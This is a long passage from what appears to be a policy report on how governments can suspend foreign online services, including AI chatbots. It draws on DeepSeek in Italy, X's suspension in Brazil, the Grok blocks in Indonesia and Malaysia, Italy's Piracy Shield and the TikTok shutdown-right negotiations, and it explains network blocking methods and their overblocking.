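For data protection, though, stopping the service may be enough. The Garante objected that DeepSeek collected Italians' data without proper explanation and stored it in China. A copy in Milan sends nothing to China, and the firm that runs it answers to the Garante for any personal data it processes. Because the firm is in Italy, inspectors can visit it and courts can enforce a fine. If the order had moved Italians from DeepSeek's website to copies like this one, it would have achieved most of what the Garante wanted.

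One privacy problem would remain if DeepSeek trained its model on personal data gathered from the web. Models can sometimes repeat pieces of their training data, and every copy would carry the same private details. The Garante had also asked DeepSeek whether it used such data, but left that question to its longer investigation.

The argument fails if a government is worried about what the model can do. If a model helps people break into computer systems, a private copy is at least as dangerous as the website, because its owner can remove the safeguards and no company monitors its use. The US government could stop Anthropic's Fable everywhere through one company because the weights had stayed on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Italy could not do the same with DeepSeek, which had released its weights publicly before the Garante sent its first question.

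## Ordering networks to block a foreign service: Brazil, Indonesia and Italy's piracy system

DeepSeek's website stayed open to Italians because the data protection authority had no power to make internet providers block it. Other authorities have that power and have used it against uncooperative owners. A Brazilian judge cut off the social network X in 2024, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the AI chatbot Grok in January 2026, and Italy's communications regulator runs a permanent system that gives providers 30 minutes to block pirated sports streams. Only Grok is an AI system, but providers use the same tools to block all three.

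### How a provider blocks a service

The cheapest method interferes with the name lookup. For a site on the provider's blocklist, the provider's resolver gives no answer or sends the user to a warning page. The site is still running, so users can reach it by switching to another resolver, such as Google's or Cloudflare's free one. An app can also skip the lookup by storing the site's numerical address in its code.

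Providers apply these blocks unevenly. After a German district government ordered providers to block foreign websites, *Government mandated blocking of foreign Web content* checked 27 providers and found that 12 had left the address of the neo-Nazi site Stormfront open. All 27 had disrupted at least some email, which relies on the same domain names as the web. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) measured the EU's ban on Russian outlets from August 2022 to September 2023. Only 45% of the measuring points ever encountered a block for outlets on the first sanctions list, and the figure was lower for outlets added later.

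A provider can also block the numerical address by setting its routers to drop everything sent there. Users can't get around this by switching to another resolver, but the service can move to a new address within minutes. A blocklist that covers only IPv4 addresses also misses a service that uses the newer IPv6.

Overblocking depends on how many sites share the blocked address. Nearly half of the addresses on the security blocklists examined in *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) hosted a single site, and fewer than 10% hosted more than 100. But large services often use a content delivery network, where thousands of sites can share one address, and blocking the entire network does far more damage. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) calculated the share of the 100 most popular sites that become unreachable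 as a censor adds networks to a blocklist. Adding Amazon's network raised the share from 1.4% to 5.5%, and later adding Cloudflare's raised it from 8.2% to 17.8%.

A provider can distinguish between sites that share an address by reading the server name. Most web traffic is encrypted, but a browser usually begins a connection by sending the site's name in readable form, so that a machine hosting many sites can present the right one. Inspection equipment in the provider's network reads that name and cuts the connection if the name is on the list. This is more precise than blocking the shared address, but the provider has to buy the equipment and run its customers' traffic through it. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the real name and shows only a general one belonging to the delivery network. The provider must then let the connection through or block every site that uses the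 same general name.

Users can get around all of these methods with a VPN. Blocking a server name also blocks every service that shares it. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock, for example, send requests for many companies' models to the same server name, so blocking it to stop one model would stop all the others too.

### X in Brazil

The Brazilian case began on 7 August 2024, when the Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes gave X two hours to block several profiles, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Primeira Turma do STF tem unanimidade para suspensão do X no Brasil* (2024). The order came out of a criminal investigation in which police had found an organised effort to threaten and coerce federal police officers, as another justice, Cármen Lúcia (2024), wrote in her vote. X refused and closed its Brazilian office ten days later, which left nobody in the country to receive the court's orders.

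Moraes had the court post its next summons on X, giving the company 24 hours to name a legal representative in Brazil. The Supremo Tribunal Federal's *ADPF 1190 / DF* (2024), which summarises a challenge by the Brazilian bar association, records the complaint that nobody had served a summons this way before. Posting the summons was faster than sending an order through an embassy, as Italy did with DeepSeek. When X missed the deadline, Moraes suspended the whole network.

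| Date in 2024 | Time from the suspension order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 23 days before | Moraes orders X to block the profiles |
| 28 August | 2 days before | The court posts its summons on X |
| 30 August | – | Moraes orders the suspension |
| 31 August | 1 day | Users lose access |
| 2 September | 3 days | A panel of the court upholds the order |
| 3 September | 4 days | Starlink agrees to block X |
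| 18 September | 19 days | Many users can reach X again |
| 20 September | 21 days | X names a legal representative |
| 8 October | 39 days | Moraes ends the suspension |

Moraes gave the telecommunications regulator, Anatel, 24 hours to carry out the suspension, as En Segundos' *Juez ordena suspender la red social X en Brasil* (2024) reported that day. He also directly ordered Apple, Google and the internet providers to obstruct the app. According to the vote of Moraes (2024), he suspended that part of the order the same day, so the instruction to block X reached more than 20,000 providers through Anatel. Brasil de Fato reported that users lost access on 31 August.

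Brazil therefore cut most users off from a large foreign service in about a day without any help from its owner. It had some advantages that another government might lack. The dispute had been building for three weeks, so the order surprised nobody, and Anatel already had a working channel to the providers. X's traffic was also easy to identify because it came from X's own network addresses.

### Starlink and the frozen accounts

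One provider, Starlink, at first refused to block X. Starlink sells satellite internet and belongs to SpaceX, which X's owner, Elon Musk, also controls. Anatel's president, Carlos Baigorri, announced the refusal on the Sunday after the order. Starlink had 224,458 fixed broadband connections, or 0.5% of the Brazilian market (Patriolino and Souza, 2024), so its refusal left a small gap in the block.

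Moraes had already frozen Starlink's Brazilian accounts to cover X's unpaid fines because he considered the two companies a single economic group. Starlink's lawyers replied that no law allows a court to freeze the property of a company that is not party to the case without first giving it due process. Starlink gave in on 3 September, still calling the freeze illegal. Anatel could have revoked its licence, and Starlink, unlike X, had paying customers and ground equipment in Brazil to lose.

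On 13 September Moraes had R$18.35 million transferred from the accounts of X and Starlink to the state and then lifted the freeze. The freeze worked as a way to collect fines, but it is less clear that it pushed X to comply, since X held out for another week. It could not have stopped the service by itself, and it depended on Musk owning a second business with money in the country. A foreign AI company with no local office will often have no such sister company, and a court that freezes the assets of a merely related firm invites the objection Starlink's lawyers raised.

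### How access came back

On 18 September X began working again for many Brazilians because the company had started sending its traffic through Cloudflare, an American content delivery network. Providers had been blocking X's own addresses, but its traffic now came from addresses it shared with many other Cloudflare customers. Abrint, an association of Brazilian internet providers, warned that blocking those addresses could take down unrelated services. X said the return of access was an inadvertent and temporary effect of changing its network supplier. Moraes treated it as deliberate evasion and set a fine of R$5 million a day.

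Anatel solved the problem with help from Cloudflare, which separated X's traffic from that of its other customers. The providers could then block X again, about a day after access had returned. If Cloudflare had refused, Anatel would have had to choose between leaving X accessible and blocking a large part of the web. A network block can therefore need more work weeks after it first succeeds, and a company that the original order never mentioned may have to do it.

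X then named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid its fines, which came to about R$28.6 million according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (2024). On 8 October Moraes ended the suspension and gave Anatel 24 hours to have service restored. The opinion of Zanin (2024), a justice on the panel, quotes the conditions Moraes had set at the start for ending the suspension, which were that X obey the court's orders, pay its fines and name a representative.

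### The censorship objection

A block on a social network also silences people who have done nothing wrong. The day after the order, Correio Braziliense's *O X da questão na regulação das redes* (2024) described how the block had sharpened the dispute between Brazilians who supported Moraes and those who saw it as censorship. The Novo party challenged the block in court. According to Supremo Tribunal Federal (2024), the party accused Moraes of acting for reasons outside the law, to hold back the views of groups opposed to him, with a direct effect on that year's municipal elections. The first round took place on 6 October, two days before X returned.

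The party also attacked the penalty for users. Moraes had set a fine of R$50,000 a day, then about US$9,000, for people and companies that reached X through a VPN. When the panel reviewed the order on 2 September, Justice Luiz Fux agreed to the suspension but objected to penalizing the general public, who had taken no part in the case. Moraes answered that the fine applied only to those who used subterfuge to evade the ruling, according to Correio Braziliense's *Turma do Supremo endossa medidas contra Musk* (2024). That hardly narrows the fine, since using a VPN to reach a blocked site could itself count as such subterfuge. Fines of this size may deter some users from using VPNs, but a government that relies on them is punishing its own citizens for a foreign company's refusal to comply.

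On the main question, the court answered that it had suspended X for disobedience. Moraes said that he had tried everything else first, including fines, and that the suspension would end as soon as the company obeyed. In his order he also accused Musk of confusing freedom of expression with a nonexistent freedom to attack others. The argument about disobedience is the better one, because a court has no authority over a company that can ignore its orders without consequence, whatever the orders are about. But this does not settle whether it was proportionate to cut off millions of people over a handful of accounts, and the Novo party's point about the elections shows how much harm that could do.

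The objection would also apply to an AI chatbot, which people use to look things up and to write, though it would carry less weight if the government feared what the system could do rather than what people were saying on it. In Brazil, one judge acted within hours, and a panel reviewed his decision three days later, while the block was in force. A government that has to act within a day could hardly hold a full hearing first, but it could hold one that week.

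### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January and summoned officials from X (The Jakarta Post, *Govt temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images*, 2026). Malaysia's communications regulator blocked it the next day and appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings. The two countries were the first to block Grok (Berry, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, 2026). The Philippines also blocked it within the week.

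It is unclear how complete these blocks were. Providers can block Grok's own website and app by name. But people can also use Grok inside X, by calling on it in a post or opening it from a menu. Those requests are encrypted and go to X's server names and addresses, so a provider cannot distinguish them from other X traffic. It can only block all of X or leave Grok available there. Malaysia's regulator described its measure as a restriction on the use of Grok on the X platform, but providers probably could not have enforced that without X's cooperation unless they had blocked X as well.

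The harmful images were appearing on X, so blocking Grok's own website would have missed much of the problem. The same difficulty will arise wherever a company builds an AI system into a product people already use, such as a search engine, an office program or a phone. The government may then have to block the whole product or ask the parent company to remove the AI from it.

Both governments lifted their blocks after negotiations with X. Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks, once the company had confirmed additional preventive and security measures (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026). On 26 January, Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, told members of parliament that Grok would stay blocked until the government was certain of compliance (The Star, *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance*,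 2026). The ministry restored access on 1 February, after 22 days. Republic World (2026) reports that X had promised in writing to improve the service and obey the law, and had told the ministry that it was restricting some features. *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (Carmona, 2026) describes the conditions as strict, and the ministry said it would keep verifying the company's measures.

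The blocks seem to have helped persuade X to negotiate, though regulators elsewhere were pressing it at the same time. They are weaker evidence than the Brazilian case that blocking can suspend a service, because X wanted to keep its users in both countries and soon offered the governments something they could accept. Nobody learned how long an incomplete block would have worked against a company that chose to resist.

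### Italy's Piracy Shield

Brazil and Indonesia each improvised a block for one service, but Italy has a permanent system for blocking illegal streams of football matches and other live broadcasts. The blocks have to be fast because blocking a match stream is useless once the match is over. Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 14 luglio 2023, n. 93* (2023) gives internet providers at most 30 minutes from notification to cut off a stream. Piracy Shield, the platform that sends the notifications, began operating in early 2024.

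A broadcaster or other rights holder first applies to the communications regulator, AGCOM. The pay-television company Sky did this in February 2026, in the case that led to AGCOM's *Determina 65/26/DDA* (2026). AGCOM can issue an interim order without hearing the other side. The order covers the streams in the application and any future domain name or IP address that carries the same content. AGCOM issued 30 such orders in 2025, according to L'Indipendente's *I quotidiani italiani vendono un decimo delle copie* (2026).

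When the rights holder later finds a stream at a new address, it can request a block without a new decision. It enters a ticket on the platform with the domain names and IP addresses, attaches evidence, and takes responsibility for the request's accuracy. The platform automatically passes the ticket to the providers, and neither they nor AGCOM check it first. According to Sommese's *Disrupting the Internet in the name of copyright*, the providers' own software fetches the latest tickets, filters the names in their resolvers and sets their routers to discard traffic to the addresses.

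Blocking within thirty minutes is possible because officials have done the slow work in advance. A government could prepare to suspend an AI service similarly by settling the legal conditions, connecting the providers and keeping a current list of the service's domain names and IP addresses. The central system is cheap. The Italian law budgets €250,000 for the platform in its first year and €100,000 a year after that, plus ten extra staff at AGCOM, and charges this to rights holders and media companies. Providers must cover their own costs.

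Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026) counts more than 121,000 blocks on domain names and 20,000 on IP addresses under the Italian system by October 2026. An AI suspension would involve far fewer blocks, so a person should have time to check each one.

#### Blocks on the wrong sites

In February 2024, within weeks of the launch, a ticket included a Cloudflare address. More than 40,000 websites became unreachable from Italy, for around 40 hours according to Sommese. The platform had no procedure at the time for removing a block.

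On 19 October 2024, at 18:56, a rights holder entered into AGCOM's blocking system a Google server name that Google Drive and YouTube both depend on, and Italians lost access to Google Drive for hours. The system withdrew the block at about 00:20, but some users were still cut off the next day because resolvers keep copies of earlier answers for a while. This is probably why *Standing up for the open Internet*, by Cloudflare employees Nemeroff and Terrell, puts the outage at more than 12 hours. A government that suspends a service by mistake should also expect some users to remain cut off for a while after it reverses the order.

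Most mistaken blocks are smaller and last longer. AGCOM does not publish its blocklist, so *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, uses a leaked copy that they checked against official lookup tools. It listed 10,918 IP addresses and 42,654 domain names from February 2024 to June 2025. The researchers found 7,114 other domain names affected by the blocks, opened the sites that still responded, and identified 510 that had nothing to do with streaming, including those of a car mechanic, a nunnery and a telehealth charity. Blocks on IP addresses caused 508 of the 510 cases. The true number is probably higher, because many sites did not respond and the researchers had no complete list of domain names.

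These sites were affected because nobody removed outdated entries from the list. At the end of the period, 98.6% of the numerical addresses were still on it, although only about half still responded. Hosting companies had given some of them to new customers. A Portuguese hosting firm unknowingly rented a blocked address and found out only when its emails to Italian customers stopped arriving. The affected domain names stayed blocked for about 320 days on average. Since October 2024, owners of blocked sites have been able to ask AGCOM to remove them from the list, but according to Sommese they must do so within five days, and an owner who cannot see the list may not find out in time.

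The list even included an address that Telecom Italia was using for the warning page it showed people who tried to visit blocked sites. Sommese and colleagues see a national security risk in this, because an attacker with access to the platform could enter the address of an essential service, and the providers' machines would cut it off within half an hour. AGCOM keeps a list of addresses that the platform must never block, but few operators know everything their services depend on. AGCOM commissioner Elisa Giomi has called for the platform's suspension. Another commissioner, Massimiliano Capitanio, insists in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Cloudflare prove it wants to block piracy* that the measures are "targeted and proportionate", which is hard to reconcile with the Google Drive outage.

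A block that expires unless an official renews it would prevent many of these errors. Until a recent change in French law, a regulator checked each request and set an end date for each block, and Sommese and colleagues found few complaints of collateral damage in France. Checking takes time, but a government with 24 hours can spend an hour on it.

#### Whether the streams stop

Pirates quickly move blocked sites to new addresses. Sommese and colleagues followed 6,630 blocked domain names and found that 5,259 later pointed to at least one new numerical address. For 4,039 of those, at least one of the new addresses was not on the blocklist, so anyone using a resolver outside the system could watch again. Customers using their provider's resolver were still blocked by domain name, unless the pirates had changed the name too.

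Evidence on how viewers responded is mixed. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* reports on an Italian traffic study from the system's first year that found signs of a fall in illegal viewing. An industry survey presented in 2026 and summarised by MIA Market also found less piracy than in earlier years, but it covers films and series as well as sport and cannot show that the blocks caused the drop. However, TorrentFreak's *‘Piracy Shield’ Fails to Convert Pirates to Paying Subscribers, Data Suggest* cites AGCOM's own figures, which showed no rise in viewing on legal services. That matters to football leagues because they want subscribers, but a government suspending an AI system would care only about whether people stopped using it, so the traffic study is more relevant here.

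An AI company should be easier to block than a pirate site, because customers look for it by name and businesses that have built its model into their software will not switch to a new address every weekend. But X was also well known, and it evaded Brazil's block by changing its supplier.

#### The dispute with Cloudflare

Many pirate sites use Cloudflare as a delivery network, a resolver or both, so AGCOM wanted Cloudflare included in the system. In October 2024 Parliament explicitly extended the blocking duty to VPN companies and public resolvers anywhere in the world. It also loosened the test for blocking an address, which now requires the site to be used "predominantly" for illegal activity rather than only for it. At the time of their study, Sommese and colleagues knew of only one public resolver that had begun to comply, Google's.

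According to AGCOM's *Delibera N. 49/25/CONS* (2025), the regulator wrote to Cloudflare in March and May 2024 and invited it to a meeting in January 2025, but got no response. Nemeroff and Terrell, however, write that the company met AGCOM in 2024 to explain the system's flaws. TorrentFreak's *Cloudflare Must Block ‘Piracy Shield’ Domains and IP Addresses Across its Service* reports that in December 2024 a Milan court ordered Cloudflare to block pirate football streams. On 18 February 2025 AGCOM ordered the company to block the domain names and IP addresses that rights holders had reported over the previous six months. Cloudflare did not comply, and ten months later AGCOM fined it €14.2 million.

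Cloudflare argued that it could not filter its resolver, which serves users worldwide, without slowing it down for everyone, and threatened to leave Italy, according to TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites*. AGCOM rejected the technical argument. In court, Cloudflare added that its European seat is in Portugal, so only the Portuguese authorities could act against it, and that AGCOM may not give binding orders to firms based abroad. It also objected that the law caps fines at 2% of revenue in Italy, or about €140,000 by its own calculation. Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM* reported in July 2026 that an administrative court in Rome had dismissed the case in full. Borsa Italiana's *Piracy Shield* quotes Cloudflare announcing a further appeal.

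Cloudflare has a commercial interest in resisting, but the European Commission also criticised the lack of oversight in a June 2025 letter, and the leaked blocklist supports much of what the company says about overblocking. The dispute shows that a 30-minute deadline has little effect on a foreign intermediary that refuses to comply. Sixteen months after the order, AGCOM had won a judgment but still faced another appeal.

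Cloudflare had helped Brazil within about a day. The Brazilian request was much narrower. It concerned one named customer, and Cloudflare could carry it out on its delivery network without changing its resolver. In France, Cloudflare also blocks pirate sports sites only on its delivery network. A Paris court accepted this in October 2026 and refused to impose the penalties the broadcaster Canal+ had requested, according to Slashdot's *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties In France* (2026).

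A delivery network can block one customer's site in a single country without affecting other sites, which an internet provider often cannot do. Several large AI services depend on Cloudflare, and ChatGPT went down when Cloudflare's network failed in November 2025. To block a service this way, a government needs to know which delivery network the service uses and whom to contact there. It also has to keep that information current, because the AI company can change networks overnight.

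## TikTok in the United States: a shutdown right written into an agreement

American officials tried to arrange in advance, with the owner's consent, a way to stop TikTok, whereas Brazil's Supreme Court had to find companies that could block X after X had refused to obey it. By August 2022 the officials had a draft agreement under which TikTok would run on the servers of another American company, which could shut it off. The government never signed the agreement. Congress instead made app stores and hosting companies liable for supporting TikTok, and in January 2025 the service went offline for several hours.

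The Chinese company ByteDance owned the social network TikTok, which had about 170 million monthly users in the United States, according to the D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that later heard the company's case. TikTok's recommendation engine, an AI system, decides what each user sees. It collects candidate videos, and machine-learning models then score and rank them. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use the engine to influence opinion and could obtain data about users.

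In 2019 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that checks foreign investments for security risks, began reviewing ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok in America. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up the American business. ByteDance sued, and the two sides put the lawsuit on hold while they negotiated. By TikTok's count they held at least 14 meetings or calls.

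### Who would have run the service

The Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), a collection of documents from TikTok's later lawsuit, contains the draft agreement of 23 August 2022. The draft would have given day-to-day control of the American service to a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security. The subsidiary's three directors had to be American citizens who had never worked for ByteDance, and the government could reject any candidate. The directors had to put national security, as the government defined it, ahead of the subsidiary's interests. ByteDance would fund the subsidiary but have almost no say in how it was run.

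The American cloud company Oracle would host the service in its data centres in the United States. Some content delivery servers could stay outside Oracle's cloud, but Oracle would monitor them. TikTok could not dismiss Oracle without the government's written consent, and the government could demand a replacement. The draft also barred ByteDance from owning any part of Oracle, and Oracle from acquiring a share of TikTok. Oracle could talk to the government without ByteDance's knowledge.

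ByteDance would still have written the software, including the recommendation engine. It would have passed each new version to Oracle through a secure facility, where Oracle's engineers could inspect the code. Only Oracle and the subsidiary could turn that code into a running program, and the engine could be trained only in Oracle's cloud. Oracle had to finish inspecting phone app updates before users received them, but it had up to 30 days to inspect server updates after they went live. A harmful change to the recommendation engine could therefore have been in use for a month before Oracle had to examine it.

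An update can make a safe program unsafe overnight. *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (Harrell, 2025) argues that encryption and outside storage can reduce many data risks, but that the danger of malware stays high while a company keeps control of the software. It also points out that a public list of major cyber incidents since 2006 appears to contain none in which Beijing clearly relied on a large international Chinese technology company. The fear was that ByteDance could be forced to help China's security services, since Chinese law can compel companies to do so.

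### How a stop would have worked

TikTok called the shutdown right a "kill switch", and the government called it a "temporary stop". The draft contained three ways to suspend the service.

| Route | What sets it off | Who acts | Time allowed | Who can restore service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary stop | Any of twelve listed failures | The TikTok companies and Oracle | Three days | The government |
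| Government direction to Oracle | The companies do not fully carry out a temporary stop | Oracle | None stated | The government |
| Oracle's own suspension | ByteDance does not make a requested code change and Oracle finds no adequate alternative | Oracle | Two to four days after notice | Oracle, once the code is fixed |

The twelve failures were mostly breaches of the agreement. They included underfunding Oracle or the subsidiary, denying Oracle's inspectors access to the code, releasing code that Oracle had not reviewed, and keeping American users' data that ByteDance should have destroyed. Failing to get a necessary approval from the Chinese government also counted if it prevented the companies from keeping their promises. For nine of the failures, the companies had to stop the service without waiting for an order. For the other three, officials could decide that no stop was needed.

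Silicon UK's *TikTok Offered US 'Kill Switch' Over Data Concerns* describes an offer to let the government shut TikTok down if it believed the company was breaking certain rules. The draft agreement gave officials less discretion than the article suggests. Six of the twelve failures that could trigger a shutdown depended on an audit or a notification, usually from Oracle. Officials' own intelligence that Beijing was using the app against Americans would not have been enough to trigger one.

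The draft was especially weak on the recommendation engine. If Oracle found that the engine didn't work as documented and ByteDance would not correct it, the clause on the engine allowed officials only to publish the finding. Officials could separately ask ByteDance to change the code, and a refusal could eventually lead Oracle to suspend the service. But a majority of the subsidiary's directors could override the suspension by certifying that it was unnecessary.

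Oracle would not have needed ByteDance's help to stop the service, because it ran in Oracle's cloud. ByteDance had to cooperate earlier, when it moved the service there and accepted a contract that obliged Oracle to obey the government. The main attraction of a trusted host, a company that runs the service and answers to the local government, is that the owner consents while it still wants access to the market and cannot easily withdraw that consent during a crisis.

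The procedure would still have missed a 24-hour limit. The three days did not include the day of the failure, and a period ending on a weekend or federal holiday ran until the end of the next working day. A failure on a Wednesday would have given the companies until the end of Monday, or Tuesday if Monday was a holiday. The government could direct Oracle to suspend access only if the companies had not fully acted by then. These delays came from the contract and had little to do with engineering. A government could ask for the same arrangement, but with a right to order the host directly and a deadline in hours.

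Under the draft, a temporary stop would have applied only to the American platform, leaving TikTok available elsewhere. To keep Americans from switching to the global version, the draft required the companies to change the software, if necessary, so that users in the United States could not pretend to be abroad. The requirement applied "to the fullest extent possible", so some determined VPN users might still have gained access.

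### Why the government refused

CFIUS did not accept the draft. According to Fortune (2024), TikTok's lawyers complained that the committee stopped substantive negotiations after August 2022. TikTok carried out some of the measures anyway, including moving the American service to Oracle's cloud.

The government's main objection was that ByteDance would remain too involved. Some American data would still have gone to China, and executives of the American service would have stayed in close contact with ByteDance's leadership. Officials doubted that the new subsidiary would resist pressure from ByteDance and did not think they could monitor compliance with the agreement. They also doubted that Oracle could review the code well enough. Even if Oracle checked every line, they argued, China could exert influence through the app's commercial features, and reviewers would see nothing wrong in the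 code.

A government official also told the court that the shutdown right was too narrow, because it would not give Washington "anything resembling complete discretion" to close the platform based on its own assessment of the risk. TikTok's witness replied that no CFIUS agreement had ever contained a unilateral remedy this strong. Both were probably correct. The shutdown right was unusually strong for a negotiated agreement, but it covered breaches of that agreement and not every threat to national security.

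The two sides could have widened the shutdown right by letting the government order a stop for any security reason, but this would not have met the other objections. A government can stop a service only after it notices a problem, and officials were worried about manipulation too subtle for anyone to notice. They admitted that they had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, which the court thought might reflect how little they could see. A shutdown right is more useful against a danger that people can notice, such as an AI system helping people break into hospital computers.

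*Five Takeaways From the TikTok Deal* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, sides with TikTok. It argues that the company's 2022 proposal was probably sufficient, and that CFIUS left TikTok without any standard to meet by refusing it. The first point depends on how well Oracle and the subsidiary could be trusted to detect a problem, which nobody has tested. The second point is strong, because the government considered TikTok a serious threat but went without even an imperfect right to stop it while Congress worked on a law.

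### What the courts decided

On 24 April 2024 President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operation or lose the support of app stores and hosting services. TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users challenged the law under the First Amendment. They argued that the draft agreement would have met the government's concerns while restricting speech less.

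The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge on 6 December 2024. It found that the two sides largely agreed on what the draft agreement contained but disagreed on whether it was enough, and it held that this was a judgment for Congress and the president. The judges would not replace the government's assessment of a security risk with their own, particularly after more than two years of talks.

The court also thought the kill switch would raise First Amendment questions of its own, because a standing right to stop the platform would involve officials in the daily operations of a major channel of communication. A sale would not, because the new owner could show the same videos without government oversight. The objection has some force, since a company that knows officials can switch it off may remove content they dislike without being asked. But a sale takes months, and without an emergency power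 the government could not stop the service in the meantime. Narrow grounds for a stop and quick court review would reduce the danger to speech, though the government disliked the narrow grounds in TikTok's draft.

The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025, two days before it took effect. The Court relied on the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China and did not decide whether the draft agreement would have worked. Under the standard it applied, Congress did not have to choose the least restrictive solution, so TikTok could not win by showing that an alternative existed.

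### Liability for app stores and hosts

The Act forbids other companies to support a banned app, but does not order the app's owner to do anything. App stores may not distribute, maintain or update the app for users in the United States, and hosting companies may not provide the services that make this possible. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to $5,000 for each user affected. For an app with 170 million users, the maximum fine is $850 billion, more than any company could pay.

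This solves part of the jurisdiction problem. ByteDance is in China, but Apple, Google and Oracle are in the United States and have a lot to lose there. The attorney general has to investigate and go to court to collect a fine, so the law relies on companies being afraid to break it. The D.C. Circuit noted that the risk of penalties could lead companies to drop TikTok even if nobody enforced the Act.

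The two prohibitions do not require internet providers to block anything, so a service could move to a host in a country beyond American enforcement and still reach people through its website or the apps already on their phones. TikTok's American service was so large that the company could hardly have moved it overnight, but a smaller service might be able to move that quickly.

The Act is also slow. The ban on supporting TikTok took effect 270 days after the law passed, to allow time for a sale. To apply the Act to another company's app, the president must publish a notice and report to Congress at least 30 days before making a decision. The 270 days begin only after that decision, so the whole process takes about ten months. Among other companies, the Act covers only those controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only services where users can create content and view other users'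 content. A chatbot that only answers questions in private may therefore fall outside the Act, even if a foreign adversary controls it. A law meant for AI emergencies would need to define its scope differently and take effect much sooner.

### The interruption of January 2025

TikTok switched the service off itself. After the Supreme Court's ruling on Friday 17 January, the company said it would have to shut down unless the outgoing Biden administration assured TikTok's service providers that they would not face penalties. The administration said it would leave enforcement to Trump, who would take office on Monday.

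Late on Saturday, shortly before the ban began at midnight, American users who opened TikTok saw a notice that it was unavailable because of the new law. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores the same night. Other ByteDance apps, including the video editor CapCut, also went offline.

On Sunday 19 January, the day before he became president, Trump promised to sign an order delaying enforcement and said that companies that helped keep TikTok running would not be liable. TikTok began restoring service around midday and thanked him for reassuring its providers. Trump did not formally delay enforcement until 20 January, as Harrell records, so service resumed because of his promise, although American University's *New Year, New TikTok?* (2026) attributes the return to the executive order.

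Apple and Google waited longer, returning the app to their stores on 13 February, 25 days after the ban took effect, once the Justice Department had assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. Until then, people who already had TikTok could use it normally, but nobody could download or update it through the stores. Missing updates do little harm at first, but an app without security fixes becomes less safe over time.

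The interruption is weak evidence that a government can stop a service without its owner's help, because the owner stopped this one. TikTok also had a reason to make the ban visible, since millions of angry users put pressure on politicians to find an alternative. If TikTok had left the service running, Oracle would have had to choose between cutting off a large customer and risking an enormous fine, and would probably have cut TikTok off. But nobody knows how long Oracle would have taken, or whether the service would have failed all at once or piece by piece.

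The stores did act on their own, which better shows what liability can do. Apple and Google had offered no help when Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek to them, because they were free to make their own assessment. When they faced a fixed deadline and a large fine, they removed TikTok in time. But they had known the date for almost nine months, so this does not show how they would handle an order that arrived without warning.

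Restoring service depended just as much on what companies expected the government to do. The ban was still law when TikTok came back, despite Trump's promise. Oracle and TikTok's other providers accepted the risk that a later administration would enforce it, while Apple and Google wanted written assurance first. A government that suspends a service by making its suppliers liable should therefore prepare a formal release from liability as well as a suspension order. Otherwise, some suppliers will withhold their services for weeks after officials want the service restored.

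### The joint venture of 2026

Trump kept postponing enforcement while his administration looked for a buyer. In September 2025 he approved a plan to transfer the American app to a new joint venture and told the attorney general not to enforce the Act while the parties completed the deal, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. The venture closed the deal on 22 January 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait, but TikTok US is finally a done* (2026) reported. By then the ban had been in force for a year, and the government had not enforced it against anyone.

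ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture, just under the 20% threshold at which the Act treats a company as foreign-controlled. Oracle, the Emirati investment firm MGX and the private equity firm Silver Lake became major shareholders. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors were to hold another 30.1%, according to Fortune's *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (2025). ByteDance chooses one of the seven directors and has no seat on the security committee, under the terms in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

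| | Draft agreement of 2022 | Joint venture of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance develops it; training takes place in Oracle's cloud | The venture retrains, tests and updates it in Oracle's cloud |
| Hosting | Oracle | Oracle |
| Software updates | ByteDance writes them and Oracle inspects them | The venture reviews the code with Oracle's help |
| Content moderation | The subsidiary, under approved policies | The venture |
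| Oracle's share in the business | None allowed | Part-owner |
| Role of CFIUS | Supervises, and can direct Oracle to suspend service | No continuing oversight |

The venture therefore formally controls the algorithm and updates, and Oracle has the servers. According to the announcement published by Silver Lake, the American app will stay interoperable with TikTok elsewhere so American videos can reach a global audience. The algorithm's independence under this arrangement is debatable. Before the deal closed, Fortune (2025) reported that Oracle would receive a copy of the existing algorithm, while a spokesperson for the House committee on China insisted that the venture could not share any algorithm with ByteDance. The Act prohibits cooperation with ByteDance on running the recommendation algorithm. Retraining a copy on American data changes what it recommends, but the venture still starts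 from ByteDance's design, and its engineers need to understand that design well enough to maintain it alone.

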